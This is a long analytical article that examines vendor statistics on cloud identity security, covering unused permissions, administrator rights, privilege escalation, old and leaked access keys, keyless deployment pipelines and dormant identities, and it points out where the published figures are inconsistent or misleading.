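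A vendor also chooses which statistic to publish. Unit 42 could have reported the median share of permissions used, and Microsoft could have given the share for identities that are neither inactive nor all-powerful. Either number would have better described an ordinary program and would probably have been less alarming. The published percentages can still be accurate, but readers have reason to expect that they are among the more dramatic figures the same data could yield.

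Sysdig responds to such doubts by saying that its data record what customers' systems actually do, unlike "opinionated or skewed survey results". The distinction is fair. In Microsoft's *Secure employee access in the age of AI* (2025), a survey of 300 professionals in the United States, 46% named ensuring least-privilege access as a top challenge. That shows what respondents find difficult, but few of them could say from memory how many permissions their programs left unused. Logs can show the number. However, accurate logs don't make a sample representative, because the companies in it may be unusual.

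A better reason to believe the gap is large is that several organizations found one using different samples and methods. In an early example, *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender* (Yadav and Zhang, 2020) cites internal Google research showing that most permissions granted by administrators went unused over 90 days, but gives no percentage. Google, too, had a commercial interest, since the article promotes its recommendation tool. The article also reports that the French resource management company Veolia used the tool to remove 1.2 million permissions from just over 1,000 accounts of people and programs, or roughly 1,200 per account.

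Yeboah-Duako and Datta analyzed source code instead of customers' logs and found a similarly large total share of excess permissions. The applications in their sample together required about 0.4% of the permissions they held, which is even lower than Microsoft's figure. But more than half of the applications had no excess permissions, whereas almost every identity in Unit 42's sample had some.

Studies based on logs also share some weaknesses, so their agreement counts for less than if their errors were independent. They all miss some of the permissions in use where a customer has not switched on logging for reads and writes of data. Pooled figures all give great weight to identities with very broad access. Both problems make the share used look smaller, but they would have to be severe to change the conclusion that most granted permissions are unused. If Microsoft and Sysdig had missed nine-tenths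 of all use, the true share would still be only 20%.

Most of the permissions granted in these companies' clouds therefore probably went unused during the periods studied. This doesn't mean that a typical program uses 2% or 3% of its permissions. A few identities with very broad permissions can produce such a result even when most programs have narrow policies, and none of the vendors published the distribution that would show whether this happened.

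### Figures since 2024

Microsoft ended its series. Dadzie (2025), in *Important change announcement*, explained that the company was dropping Permissions Management, the source of the data, to concentrate on areas where its products stood out. Microsoft planned to retire it on October 1, 2025, but on September 29 it postponed the date to November 1 to give customers more time to migrate. It recommended a product from Delinea as an alternative. Microsoft does not appear to have used Defender for Cloud's data to publish a new overall figure for the share of permissions used.

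Microsoft's 2025 access report relies on the survey of professionals and on interviews, not on activity records. In the online summary of its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) warns that attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges, but does not estimate how common such privileges are.

AWS and Google Cloud compare permissions with activity for individual customers, so they have the records to calculate a percentage for all their customers. That would avoid the bias of studying only the buyers of a security product, but neither company seems to have published such a percentage recently.

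People still cite Sonrai's 92% figure. The company acknowledges in its blog post that it took the measurement before AI agents became common in companies' clouds. It argues that agents are making the problem worse but offers no newer measurement.

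## Standing administrator rights

Standing administrator rights give an identity full or near-full control of a cloud account permanently, not just for one task. The shares in the previous section are a poor guide to these rights, because a company could remove every unused viewing right from its cloud and still have programs that can delete everything in it. Several companies have counted the identities with standing administrator rights, and their results range from under 1% of virtual machines on AWS to more than half of all cloud identities, partly because they counted different things.

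### Rights that lead to more rights

Some identities are administrators because someone gave them an administrator role. Others hold only a few lesser rights but could use them to become administrators, which is called privilege escalation. Whether an identity can do this has little to do with how many of its permissions go unused.

Suppose the developer of the nightly program also lets it edit its own policy, perhaps so that one script can handle both the data and the setup. The program now holds three permissions and uses two every night, so its gap is 33%, far smaller than any average in the vendors' reports. But whoever controls the program can give it full control of the account by adding a line to its policy that allows every action on every resource.

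The table compares it with two other hypothetical identities.

| Identity | Permissions held | Permissions used | Gap | Could take over the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script with an administrator role | 50,000 | 500 | 99% | Yes |
| Inventory tool with viewing rights only | 1,000 | 10 | 99% | No |
| Nightly program that may edit its own policy | 3 | 2 | 33% | Yes |

The gap between granted and used permissions is the same for the most dangerous identity and the most harmless one, and it is smallest for an identity one step from full control. To find such cases, an analyst has to work out what an identity could obtain as well as what it holds. The analyst starts with the identity's effective permissions, G₀, and adds everything the identity could gain by using them, which gives G₁. Repeating this step gives G₂, and so on until nothing new appears. If the final set amounts to full control,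 the identity can escalate.

For the nightly program, G₁ already contains everything, but other chains are longer. An identity that may start virtual machines and assign roles to them could start a machine with an administrator's role, run its own code there and collect the role's temporary credentials. Neither right looks alarming in a list, and a deployment tool may use both every day. Right-sizing would then leave them in place, because it removes only rights with no logged use.

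If the company sets a permissions boundary that excludes managing accounts and access, the nightly program can't exceed that boundary by rewriting its policy. This protection fails if the program can also edit the boundary.

### Whether half of all identities are administrators

In its 2023 report, Microsoft introduced the term "super admin" for a person or workload with access to all permissions and all resources. It classified more than 50% of all identities as super admins. The share was over 45% in Azure and over 70% in Google Cloud, and Microsoft gave no figure for AWS. A year later, Microsoft called them "super identities" and reported that they still made up more than half of all identities.

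The 2024 report also found that workloads made up 70% of super identities, up from 60% a year earlier. Microsoft concluded that the problem was "even more pronounced" among workloads. But the sample contained far more workloads than people, and Microsoft's totals imply that people were more likely to be super identities. Half of the 209 million identities, or about 104 million, would be super identities. About 31 million of those would be people, out of 34.5 million people in the sample. The other 73 million would be workloads, out of 174.3 million. So roughly 91% of people would be super identities, compared with 42% of workloads.

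Microsoft did not explain how it classified an identity as super. Its 2024 definition refers to a customer's "entire cloud estate", but it is hard to believe that nine in ten people with a cloud account have full control of all of it. Microsoft may have counted anyone with full control of a single subscription, account or project, since the same report warns about individual ones that have several super identities. That would be more plausible, because many developers have full control of a small project for testing, but it would also make the finding much less serious.

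The reported rise among workloads is uncertain too. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that workloads made up more than 40% of super admins, but its later report implies 60% for the previous year. Both can be true, but "more than 40%" would be an odd way to describe 60%, so Microsoft may have reversed the ratio in one of the reports.

### How far provider defaults explain the figures

Google Cloud had the highest share of super identities. In older Google Cloud organizations, the default service account may automatically receive the Editor role. Microsoft found that over 60% of Google Cloud projects had service accounts with overly permissive Owner or Editor roles, granted directly or inherited from a higher level.

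However, Editor does not include every permission, so an account with that role would not meet a strict reading of Microsoft's definition. If Microsoft counted Editor anyway, the default could explain much of the 70%. Otherwise, customers must have granted most of the access themselves.

*State of Cloud Security* (2024), by the monitoring company Datadog, measured the default's effect more directly, using data collected from thousands of Datadog customers in September 2024. It found that 13% of Google Cloud virtual machines had Editor permissions on their project because they used the default service account with unrestricted access scopes. Another 20% could read all of the project's stored files through the same account. The combined share was 33%, down from 37% in 2023.

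The two groups also show how an analysis could overstate the problem. If it checked only the default accounts' roles and ignored access scopes, some machines that can only read files would appear to have full Editor rights.

Datadog found that 15% of Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) on Google's managed service ran with a privileged service account. In 6% of clusters this was the default account with unrestricted scopes, and in 9% it was an account that the customer managed. Without the default account, more than half of the privileged clusters would still have been privileged.

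Google changed the default in May 2024, too late to affect either of Microsoft's reports. The change probably had little effect on Datadog's results either, since it had been in force for only four months and applied only to new organizations. Even when an older organization turns off the automatic grant, accounts that already have the role keep it.

Google's default cannot explain the 45% in Azure, where Microsoft reported that more than 85% of companies had identities with overly permissive Contributor roles. New AWS roles start with no permissions, so an administrator role exists there only because a person or a deployment tool attached a broad policy to it.

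### Virtual machines on AWS

Datadog's 2024 figures for virtual machines on EC2 separate holding administrator rights from being able to obtain them:

- Less than 1% of machines had administrator privileges.
- 2.8% had permissions that would let an attacker become an administrator, for example by creating a new user with administrator privileges.
- 4.3% had permissions that would let an attacker move elsewhere in the account, for example by connecting to other machines.
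- 17.6% had excessive access to data, such as the right to list and read the files in every S3 bucket in the account.

Datadog classed just over 18% of machines as overprivileged in total, so many must fall into more than one group. Searching only for administrator roles would have missed most of the machines from which an attacker could take over the account, and nearly all of those with access to every bucket. That access may be all an intruder needs to steal data. Datadog noted that these configurations had become less common since the previous year.

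Datadog's result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. If about 42% of workload identities really had full control, it would be surprising for fewer than 1% of EC2 machines to have administrator rights. Some of the gap may come from what each company counted. Datadog counted machines, while Microsoft counted identities across three clouds, including many that were inactive. AWS may also have had far fewer super identities than Azure and Google Cloud. Still, the contrast is another reason to suspect that Microsoft defined full access loosely.

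Microsoft's and Datadog's figures for S3 access are compatible because Microsoft counted accounts and Datadog counted machines. Microsoft reported in 2023 that over 70% of AWS accounts had at least one EC2 machine with access to all S3 buckets, while Datadog found such access on 17.6% of machines. If each machine independently had a 17.6% chance of this access, an account with seven machines would have a 74% chance of having at least one machine with it.

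Datadog found similar problems on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where 10% of clusters gave their machines a role with full administrator access, a path to it, overly broad access to data or the ability to reach other workloads across the account. The risk is greater than on a single-purpose machine because one machine in a cluster often runs dozens of applications, and by default an intruder in any of them could steal the machine's credentials. Customers also create roles for outside software vendors, and Datadog found that 10% of these integrations let the vendor read all the data in the account or take the account over.

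The harm an administrator can do also depends on which account it is in. Companies with many AWS accounts usually group them under a management account, which can by design access all the others. Datadog found that at least 6% of organizations ran EC2 machines in this account in 2024. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) puts the share at 14%, up from 9% in 2025. The 2026 edition does not repeat the figures on machines with administrator rights, so it does not show whether the 2024 improvement continued.

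### Whether machines or people have more dangerous access

The *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* from the security company Tenable appears to compare human and non-human identities directly. Tenable (2026) analyzed data from scans of public cloud and enterprise environments between April and October 2025, and continued some of the work on AI until December. It concluded that non-human identities represented a higher risk (52%) than human ones (37%). The percentages refer to "critical" excessive permissions. Elsewhere in the report, Tenable uses that label for identities that are administrators or can escalate to administrator, so the label appears to combine the two conditions that Datadog separates.

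Tenable has been inconsistent about what the percentages count. Its press release (Tenable, 2026) doesn't state the unit or the number of organizations or identities in the sample. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), a blog post published the same day, reports that 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. But the description of the post's chart refers to organizations, and the caption gives 37% as the share of overprivileged non-human identities that are inactive.

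Two Tenable employees have since described the figures as shares of organizations. Brinton Taylor, a product marketing manager, told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organizations had non-human identities with critical excessive permissions. Nigel Ng, a senior vice president, described the figures the same way in an article for TechNode Global. SecurityBrief UK's *AI, cloud adoption driving new surge in cyber exposure* (2026) also refers to organizations. One of the report's key findings supports this reading, since it concerns organizations that "possess non-human identities with critical" excessive permissions, and 52% is the figure that fits it.

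The 37% is therefore more likely a share of organizations, but an earlier result leaves some doubt. Tenable (2024) found that 35% of human identities in AWS had critical permissions. If that share stayed roughly the same, well over 37% of organizations should have had at least one person with such permissions, unless nearly all of these people worked for a minority of organizations. Tenable would have to publish its calculation to settle the question.

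The unit determines what the comparison means. If 52% of non-human identities have critical permissions and only 37% of human ones do, a typical machine identity is more likely than a typical person to have dangerous access. If the figures are shares of organizations, the opposite may be true, because organizations have more machine identities and therefore more chances to have a dangerous one. When each of *n* identities independently has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance that an organization has at least one is:

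1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In an organization with 100 people and 500 machine identities, close to the five-to-one ratio in Microsoft's data, a 37% chance that at least one person has critical permissions implies a probability of about 0.46% per person, while a 52% chance that at least one machine identity has them implies about 0.15% per machine identity. Each person would therefore be about three times as likely as each machine identity to have critical permissions. Under these assumptions, a machine identity would be more likely than a person to have them only if there were fewer than about 1.6 machine identities per person. These probabilities are only illustrations, because critical permissions tend to cluster in badly managed organizations.

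A change of unit might also explain why Tenable's findings seem to have reversed. *Who's Afraid of a Toxic Cloud Trilogy*, which discusses the 2024 data, reports that people had significantly more risky excessive permissions than non-human identities did. In AWS, 87% of human identities had excessive permissions of critical or high severity. Across the three large clouds, the share was 23% for human and non-human identities combined. These figures count identities, so they can't show whether machines have since overtaken people.

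Sysdig's claim that machine identities are "7.5x more risky" than human ones has the same problem and another of its own. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) bases the figure on its finding that 60% of organizations had risky service accounts and 8% had risky users, a ratio of 7.5. A service account counted as risky if it had administrator-level access and its access keys were not regularly replaced. A user counted as risky, with or without administrator rights, if they lacked either regular key replacement or multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in.

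It is unclear whether the mismatch makes the ratio too high or too low, because Sysdig doesn't make clear whether a user had to fail one of the two tests or both. If one was enough, every human administrator with unrotated keys already counted as risky. Applying the machine definition to people could then only lower the 8%, and the ratio would rise above 7.5. If a user had to fail both, the machine definition would add administrators who use multifactor authentication but don't rotate their keys, and the ratio could fall.

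The larger difficulty is that the 7.5 figure compares organizations, not identities. After excluding organizations with extreme numbers of accounts, Sysdig found an average of 152 users and 5,330 service accounts per organization. With those averages, the formula gives each user about a 0.055% chance of being risky and each service account about a 0.017% chance. A user would be about three times as likely to be risky as a service account, the reverse of Sysdig's headline. Nearly 15% of organizations also had no user accounts connected to their cloud, usually because employees signed in through an outside service. Those organizations couldn't have a risky user by Sysdig's definition, however much access their employees had.

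Sysdig's report also claims up to 40,000 times as many machine identities as human ones. The claim is based on averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, a ratio of about 45 to 1. Sysdig appears to have subtracted one number from the other instead of dividing. After the exclusions, the ratio is 35 to 1.

A year later, Sysdig described people as the riskier group. In *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, a summary of the 2026 report she wrote for the company, Morin (2026) called humans "still more risky than machine identities". The word "still" is puzzling after the 2025 headline. Neither her summary nor Sysdig's press release (2026) defines risk, so the change could reflect new behavior, a new definition or a switch to counting identities. If Sysdig now counts identities, the data may hardly have changed, since the 2025 averages already suggest that an individual user was more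 likely to be risky than a service account. The proportion of people also seems unchanged. The earlier figures of 152 users and 5,330 service accounts mean that people made up 2.8% of identities, the same share that Sysdig presented in 2026 as evidence of a growing imbalance.

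## Access keys that are years old

A security team can replace an old key without changing the permissions behind it, or right-size the permissions without replacing the key. A leaked copy of a long-lived key works until the owner revokes the key, so keeping a key for years gives someone more time to obtain a copy and use it. The permissions of the key's identity determine what that person can do. If the nightly program holds only the two permissions it uses, its gap is zero, but anyone who copied its key four years ago can still read the sales files. An administrator key created yesterday has had only one day to leak, but its identity may have a gap of 99%.

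### Old, unrotated, unused and leaked keys

On AWS, most long-lived keys belong to IAM users. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* explains that an IAM user can represent a person or a program. Programs often sign in with an access key, and each user can have two keys at a time, according to Tenable's *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys*.

Published figures describe keys as old, unrotated, unused or leaked. These terms are easy to confuse, and one key can fit all four. Suppose the nightly program runs on a server in the company's office and signs in to AWS with a key the developer created four years ago. That key is old but still in use. A key is unrotated if its owner has missed the deadline for replacing it, so under a 90-day rule a four-month-old key is unrotated, though few people would call it old. A key that a developer made in the spring for a single test and has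 not touched in the last 90 days is unused. A key created this morning and published by mistake at noon has leaked, even though it is new and in use.

### Datadog's measurements of key age

Datadog has the longest series on key age, drawn from thousands of organizations that use its products. For AWS, it looks at IAM users with at least one active key and counts only each user's oldest key. For Google Cloud, it looks at enabled service accounts with an active key that the customer manages. For Entra, Microsoft's identity service, it looks at registered applications with an active static secret. The figures below come from Datadog's 2024 edition, its announcement of the 2025 edition (Datadog, 2025), and its November 2026 edition.

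| | AWS users | Google service accounts | Entra applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key over one year old, 2024 | 60% | 62% | 46% |
| Key over one year old, 2025 | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| Key over three years old, 2023 | 20% | About 17% | Not given |
| Key over three years old, 2026 | 30% | 29% | About 13% |
| Active key created in the past year, 2026 | 43% | 41% | 66% |

The AWS column includes both people and programs, while the other two columns cover only workload identities. Because of the oldest-key rule, the AWS percentages are shares of users, not keys. If ten users each have a four-year-old key and a new one, all ten count as having an old key, though only half of the keys are old. The rule is a reasonable measure of risk because a thief needs only one working key.

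In 2024, more than half of the AWS users with a key over a year old had credentials unused for over 90 days. These users made up at least 30% of all AWS users with an active key. Datadog suggested that customers could easily remove these credentials.

The share of AWS users with keys over three years old has risen by half since 2023, but the number of such keys may not have grown. A company might have 100 users, 20 of them with very old keys. If it moves 40 of the others to temporary credentials and deletes their keys, the share with very old keys rises from 20% to 33%, even though the company is safer. A ban on new keys would have a similar effect, since the remaining keys could only get older. Datadog doesn't publish the number of keys, so the cause of the rise is uncertain.

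Entra's share peaked at about 17% in 2024, according to the 2026 edition. This seems inconsistent with a SecurityBrief Australia article about the 2025 edition that described an upward trend across cloud environments since 2024. Datadog may have recalculated the earlier values.

The 2026 edition does not report how many identities had keys over a year old, but the share with a recently created key gives a minimum. Every identity counted has an active key, so any without a new key must have an older one. At least 57% of AWS users, 59% of Google service accounts and 34% of Entra applications therefore had a key over a year old. If Datadog applied the oldest-key rule here too, the AWS figure is exactly 57%, slightly below the previous year's 59%. Datadog states no such rule for Google or Entra, where an identity with a new key may also have an old one. Google's share has therefore probably risen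 from 55%, while Entra's could have risen or fallen from 40%.

These numbers do not show how many of the new keys will still work in three years. Replacement keys also count as new, so Entra's 66% could reflect regular replacement, many additional keys or both. On AWS, assuming the oldest-key rule, 43% of users had a key less than a year old and 30% had one over three years old. The remaining 27% had one between one and three years old, an average of 13.5% for each year. Either owners delete or replace many keys within a few years, or they have recently been creating more than before.

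### Old keys on powerful identities

In its 2026 report, which uses scans from 2025, Tenable found that 65% of organizations had unused or unrotated keys for identities with critical or high excessive permissions, compared with 84% in 2024.

An organization needs only one such key to be counted in this group, so organizations with many identities are more likely to be counted. In the 2024 data, Tenable found that 16% of AWS users had an unused key with permissions of critical or high severity, and 12% had an unrotated one. Among Google service accounts, 12% had an unused key with such permissions, and 16% had an unrotated one.

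In *The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026*, Nuth (2026), who heads Tenable's cloud product marketing, cites the fall to 65% as a sign of improving security. He may be right, because an organization leaves the group only when it has dealt with its last risky key. But Tenable doesn't say whether it scanned the same organizations both times, and a sample with more small organizations would also have produced a lower share. In its press release, Tenable adds that 17% "of these" credentials have critical administrative privileges, but it doesn't make clear whether this is a percentage of credentials or of organizations.

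Tenable's figure fell, while Datadog found a rising share of AWS users with very old keys. Both trends can be real, because a company that removes excessive permissions from a user with a five-year-old key lowers Tenable's figure, but Datadog still counts the key as old.

Microsoft's figures on key rotation come from 2021 and 2023, and its 2024 report has none. In 2021, Microsoft reported that over 85% of organizations had Google service account keys that they managed themselves and did not rotate. In 2023, it put that share at over 50%, and found that over 45% of organizations had AWS keys they had not rotated for at least six months. The drop in the Google figure is large, but Microsoft's sample had changed between the two reports, and it set no minimum age for counting a Google key as unrotated.

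### Static keys for AI services

Cloud providers have recently added another kind of long-lived key, for programs that send requests to AI models through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Foundry. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of organizations using such services rose from 13% to 21% on AWS, from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud and from 11% to 16% on Azure, according to Datadog's 2026 edition.

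Nearly half of the organizations that use Gemini use long-lived Gemini keys, whereas only 17% of those on Bedrock use Bedrock keys. Azure creates long-lived keys automatically with each Foundry resource, and 97% of organizations leave them enabled, which shows how rarely customers change the default. The Azure figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it includes organizations that have keys enabled but don't use them. Unused Foundry keys are still a risk, since they work for anyone who obtains them.

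Thieves can resell access to AI models at the key owner's expense. Datadog names a second motive, distillation (training one model on another's output). In Datadog's 2024 edition, Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso had already observed that attackers were turning to language models. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free BeyondTrust tool that decodes leaked Bedrock keys and detects "phantom" IAM users.

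Tenable found keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in the cloud data of 3% of organizations. Keys can be exposed through state files, where deployment tools record what they have set up. Nuth warns that these tools often write a key there in plain text unless a developer marks it as sensitive, and teams commonly keep these files in shared storage buckets.

Where an AI service accepts temporary credentials, Datadog recommends that programs use those instead of a static key.

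### How soon someone uses a leaked key

Several researchers have leaked AWS keys on purpose to see what happens. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live key in each of 75 GitHub code repositories, made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours, and logged every use of the keys. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first uses of a key came at around eight.

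Few of the visitors tried to do anything with the accounts. Outsiders made 139 requests with the keys, but 134 only checked whether a key worked. The other five, all from one machine, listed the account's virtual machines and database tables. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar test in which visitors tried AWS keys within minutes, nearly all of them from a single company. In another experiment, by the firm Cybenari, someone used a token within 127 seconds of its being leaked on GitHub, according to ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*. These tests show that automated scanners find keys on GitHub quickly, but not that most keys reach a serious attacker within minutes.

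The SANS Internet Storm Center also mentions leaked keys that nobody tested until days later, although a crawler may have picked them up much earlier. Keys can also leak outside code repositories. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identified 1,748 valid keys for 14 services on live websites. Most of these exposures existed only in the published version of the site, so a scan of the source code would have missed them.

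An attacker who does act may need very little time. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed in November 2025. The attacker found test credentials in a public storage bucket and had full administrator access eight minutes after breaking in.

To limit the damage, AWS attaches a quarantine policy to users whose keys it knows have leaked, which denies them certain dangerous actions. In Codatus's test, AWS took between 4.5 and 9 hours to attach the policy. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that an attacker can still do serious harm with the policy in place.

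Many owners never revoke a leaked key. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) rechecked 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years and found that 88% still worked. Among the 2,903 working keys with readable creation dates, the median age was five years, and in 86% of cases the user had no newer key. In separate research on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-sharing sites, Truffle Security found that 80.9% of more than 22,000 leaked secrets of various kinds still worked after six months.

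Truffle Security calculated the median age of five years from leaked keys that still worked, which excluded every key an owner had revoked. The median is therefore not a measure of how long leaked keys typically survive. The 86% also overstates how rarely owners replace leaked keys, because it leaves out those who replaced a key and deleted the old one.

The age of these keys is a poor guide to the damage they could do. Where Truffle Security could see the bill, the median account had spent three cents in the previous month, so a typical old key probably gave access to an abandoned experiment. But 768 keys gave full control of a company's AWS account. Of these, 526 were root keys, which belong to the account itself and have permissions that the owner can't reduce.

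### Replacing keys or abolishing them

Microsoft and Tenable both advise customers to rotate keys about every 90 days. Many companies have long ignored this advice. In data from over 600 organizations, 75% of AWS users had an active key more than 90 days old, according to Security Boulevard's *Datadog Details Most Common AWS Security Mistakes* (2022).

To rotate the nightly program's key on AWS, the developer creates a second key, gives it to the program and checks that the program still runs. The developer then deactivates the first key, and can reactivate it if the program fails. The last step is to delete the first key. If the developer forgets to deactivate it, an attacker has two working keys to steal instead of one.

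How much rotation helps depends on how long an attacker takes to use a leaked key. Suppose a key is equally likely to leak on any day of its life, the owner never notices, and the attacker first uses the copy after a delay *d*. If the owner replaces the key every *T* days, the share of leaks that rotation makes harmless is:

*d* / *T*, up to a maximum of 100%

If an attacker uses a leaked key after eight minutes, rotating keys every 90 days stops about one leak in 16,000. If the attacker takes 60 days, rotation stops two-thirds of leaks, and at 90 days or more it stops all of them. Rotation is almost useless against scanners that watch GitHub, but effective against someone who finds a key in an old backup or dataset. The five-year-old keys that Truffle Security found would have stopped working years ago if their owners had followed a 90-day schedule. The calculation assumes that the replacement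 key doesn't leak too, but it may if the developer pastes it into the same public file.

Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, recommends replacing static keys with the temporary credentials that all three clouds supply. He also suggests policies that stop developers from creating new static credentials, though such policies don't remove existing keys.

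A short lifetime alone doesn't stop a fast attacker. By the same formula, if an attacker took eight minutes to use a one-hour token, the token would have expired first in only about 13% of cases. Temporary credentials help more because nobody has to copy them into configuration files, so they have fewer chances to leak, and a copy left in an old file soon stops working.

It is unclear how many attacks abolishing long-term keys would prevent. Jennifer Paz of AWS writes that exposed long-term credentials are still the most common entry point in the incidents its response team sees. Datadog reports a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with a software vulnerability. An attacker who enters that way may be able to steal temporary credentials from the machine, and Datadog describes malware that does so. Still, the case for abolition is stronger wherever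 a program can use temporary credentials, because it removes a route that attackers often take and leaves no key to rotate. Rotation remains useful for keys that a company can't yet replace, and unused keys only need to be deleted.

### Deployment pipelines without keys

A deployment pipeline automatically tests new code and installs it in the cloud. It often runs outside the customer's cloud, on a service such as GitHub Actions, and usually has broad permissions because it must create and change many resources. Developers have traditionally given it a long-lived key. With keyless authentication, which is based on the OpenID Connect standard, the pipeline instead proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives short-lived credentials.

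In its 2026 edition, Datadog examined how organizations using GitHub Actions sign in to each cloud:

| Cloud | Only keyless | Both methods | Only long-lived credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The share of organizations on AWS that use only keyless authentication has grown; it was 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. On Azure, only 5% use keyless authentication exclusively, but 57% use it for at least some sign-ins. Datadog counts organizations rather than pipelines, so a company with 99 keyless pipelines and one that uses a key is counted as using both methods.

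Datadog identified the methods from logs of successful activity, so it counted only credentials that pipelines had used. A company that switched every pipeline to keyless authentication but never deleted the old keys would appear in the first column. Anyone with a copy of one of those keys could still use it to deploy code or delete resources.

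## Dormant identities that keep their permissions

A dormant identity has used none of its permissions during the lookback window but still holds them. Its gap is 100%, whether it holds three permissions or 50,000. A dormant identity may be safe to delete, whereas one with a 97% gap is still in use.

Published averages mix these two cases. Suppose a company has ten workload identities with 100 permissions each. Four of them run working programs and use 20 permissions each, and six are dormant. The average share used is 8%. If the company deletes the six dormant identities, the average rises to 20%, although the four working programs have exactly the same excess permissions as before. In general, if *d* is the share of identities that are dormant:

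average share used by all identities = (1 − *d*) × average share used by active identities

Microsoft's 2024 report found that workload identities used 3% of their permissions and that 40% of these identities were inactive. If the 3% is an average across identities, with inactive ones counted as 0%, the active ones used about 5%. If 80% had been inactive, as in the previous year's data, the same usage among active identities would have given an average of 1%.

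### Why nobody notices

When an employee leaves, the company records the date in several systems. A program has no leaving date and may run less and less often until it stops, as Microsoft points out in the 2024 report. In its 2021 report, Microsoft found that more than 85% of organizations using Azure had over-permissive users and service principals left over from finished projects.

If the shop replaces its sales system and the developer of the nightly program changes jobs, the program's role remains. A colleague who finds it can see what it is allowed to do but not why it exists. *How to Review and Clean Up Entra ID Enterprise Apps* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2021) describes this difficulty even with applications the writer had approved himself. He found 16 that he could remove at once and several that needed more investigation. Some had held their permissions since 2015, and he had to search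 the internet to find out what they were.

In a large company, the person reviewing an identity usually didn't create it. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* describes unused roles in an AWS account. Its writer couldn't tell who had made them, or whether someone might need one to set up a Kubernetes cluster in an emergency. The article says security teams fail to act on alerts because of such doubts. Developers also embed workload identities in code, which, according to Microsoft, makes them harder to remove without unintended consequences.

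### Microsoft's figures for inactive workloads

Microsoft has published three figures for the share of workload identities that are inactive:

| Report | Inactive workload identities | Definition of inactive | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 40% | Not stated | Over 150 organizations |
| 2023 | Over 80% | Used no permissions in 90 days | Over 500 risk assessments |
| 2024 | 40% | Did not log in or use any permissions in 90 days | Customers of Permissions Management |

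Microsoft credited the fall from 80% to 40% to Permissions Management, which it said had made inactive identities easier to see. It added that organizations were beginning to realize that securing workload identities is important.

The product would have needed a very large effect to halve the share of inactive identities in a year. Of every 100 workload identities, 80 were inactive at the start. To reach 40% through deletion alone, customers would have had to delete about 67 of those 80, leaving 33 identities. Yet in the same report, Microsoft described rapid growth in workload identities. Without any deletions, the number of active identities would have had to rise from 20 to 120, and a tool for finding inactive identities would not cause that.

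A change in the sample could explain the fall more easily. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis service that covers the company, notes that Permissions Management became generally available in 2022, so many of its customers in 2023 were probably new. The 2021 figure also fits poorly with Microsoft's explanation, because the share was already close to 40% before the product's general release. The share then doubled by 2023, and the same factor might have caused both that rise and the later fall.

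A few very large customers could have moved the figure by joining or leaving. The averages in Sysdig's 2025 report imply that the 11% of organizations it excluded as extreme held almost nine-tenths of all service accounts. A change in the mix of clouds could also have moved the figure. Microsoft's 2023 report found that over 40% of identities on AWS and over 70% on Azure were inactive, counting people and software together, so a sample with more AWS accounts would tend to have a lower share of inactive identities.

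The definition may also have changed. If the nightly program obtains a token for each run but the customer doesn't log reads and writes of data, the records could show logins but no use of permissions. The program would then be inactive under the 2023 definition and active under the 2024 one. Microsoft did not say whether it had changed its calculation or only its wording.

The product probably helped some customers, but the published numbers can't show that it caused the fall. To settle the question, Microsoft would have to track the same customers, using one definition throughout, and publish how many workload identities they created, deleted and left inactive each month before and after adopting the product. It would also need figures from similar companies that didn't use it. This evidence may no longer exist, since Microsoft told customers that it would delete the product's data collection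 when it retired the product.

### Dormant administrators

In its 2026 report, Tenable found that, on average, 49% of identities that had administrator rights or could obtain them had not been used in 90 days. The figure covers people as well as software. Tenable did not say what it averaged over. If it averaged each organization's percentage, a company with two such identities would count as much as one with 2,000.

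In its blog post on the report, Tenable gives a lower figure for software, with 37% of highly overprivileged non-human identities inactive. That number is suspicious because Tenable also uses 37% for people with critical excessive permissions, but elsewhere in the post it says that over a third of these non-human roles are inactive. If the 49% and the 37% are both correct and describe the same kind of permissions, dormancy must be more common among powerful human accounts than among powerful workloads. People would also have to make up at least 19% of the group described by the 49% figure, and more if any of their accounts were active.

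Tenable describes the inactive non-human roles as a large but "easily mitigated" exposure. That is true of roles nobody will need again, but 90 days of inactivity doesn't reliably identify those roles.

### Hard cases for a 90-day rule

A 90-day rule can class an identity as dormant even though it is still needed. A program that closes the company's accounts on one day each year would be classed as dormant for about nine months of every year. Even a job that runs on the first day of each quarter can go 92 days between runs. In its guidance on unused applications, Microsoft advises administrators to ask whether an application is needed only at certain times of the year. They could also check AWS's 400-day record of the services each identity used.

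A longer window doesn't help with a disaster-recovery role, which a company may need for the first time in five years. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* explains how to exclude roles with a particular tag from the analysis. This prevents false alarms but also hides the role after the company abandons the recovery plan. Regular drills are safer because they leave activity in the log and show whether the role still works.

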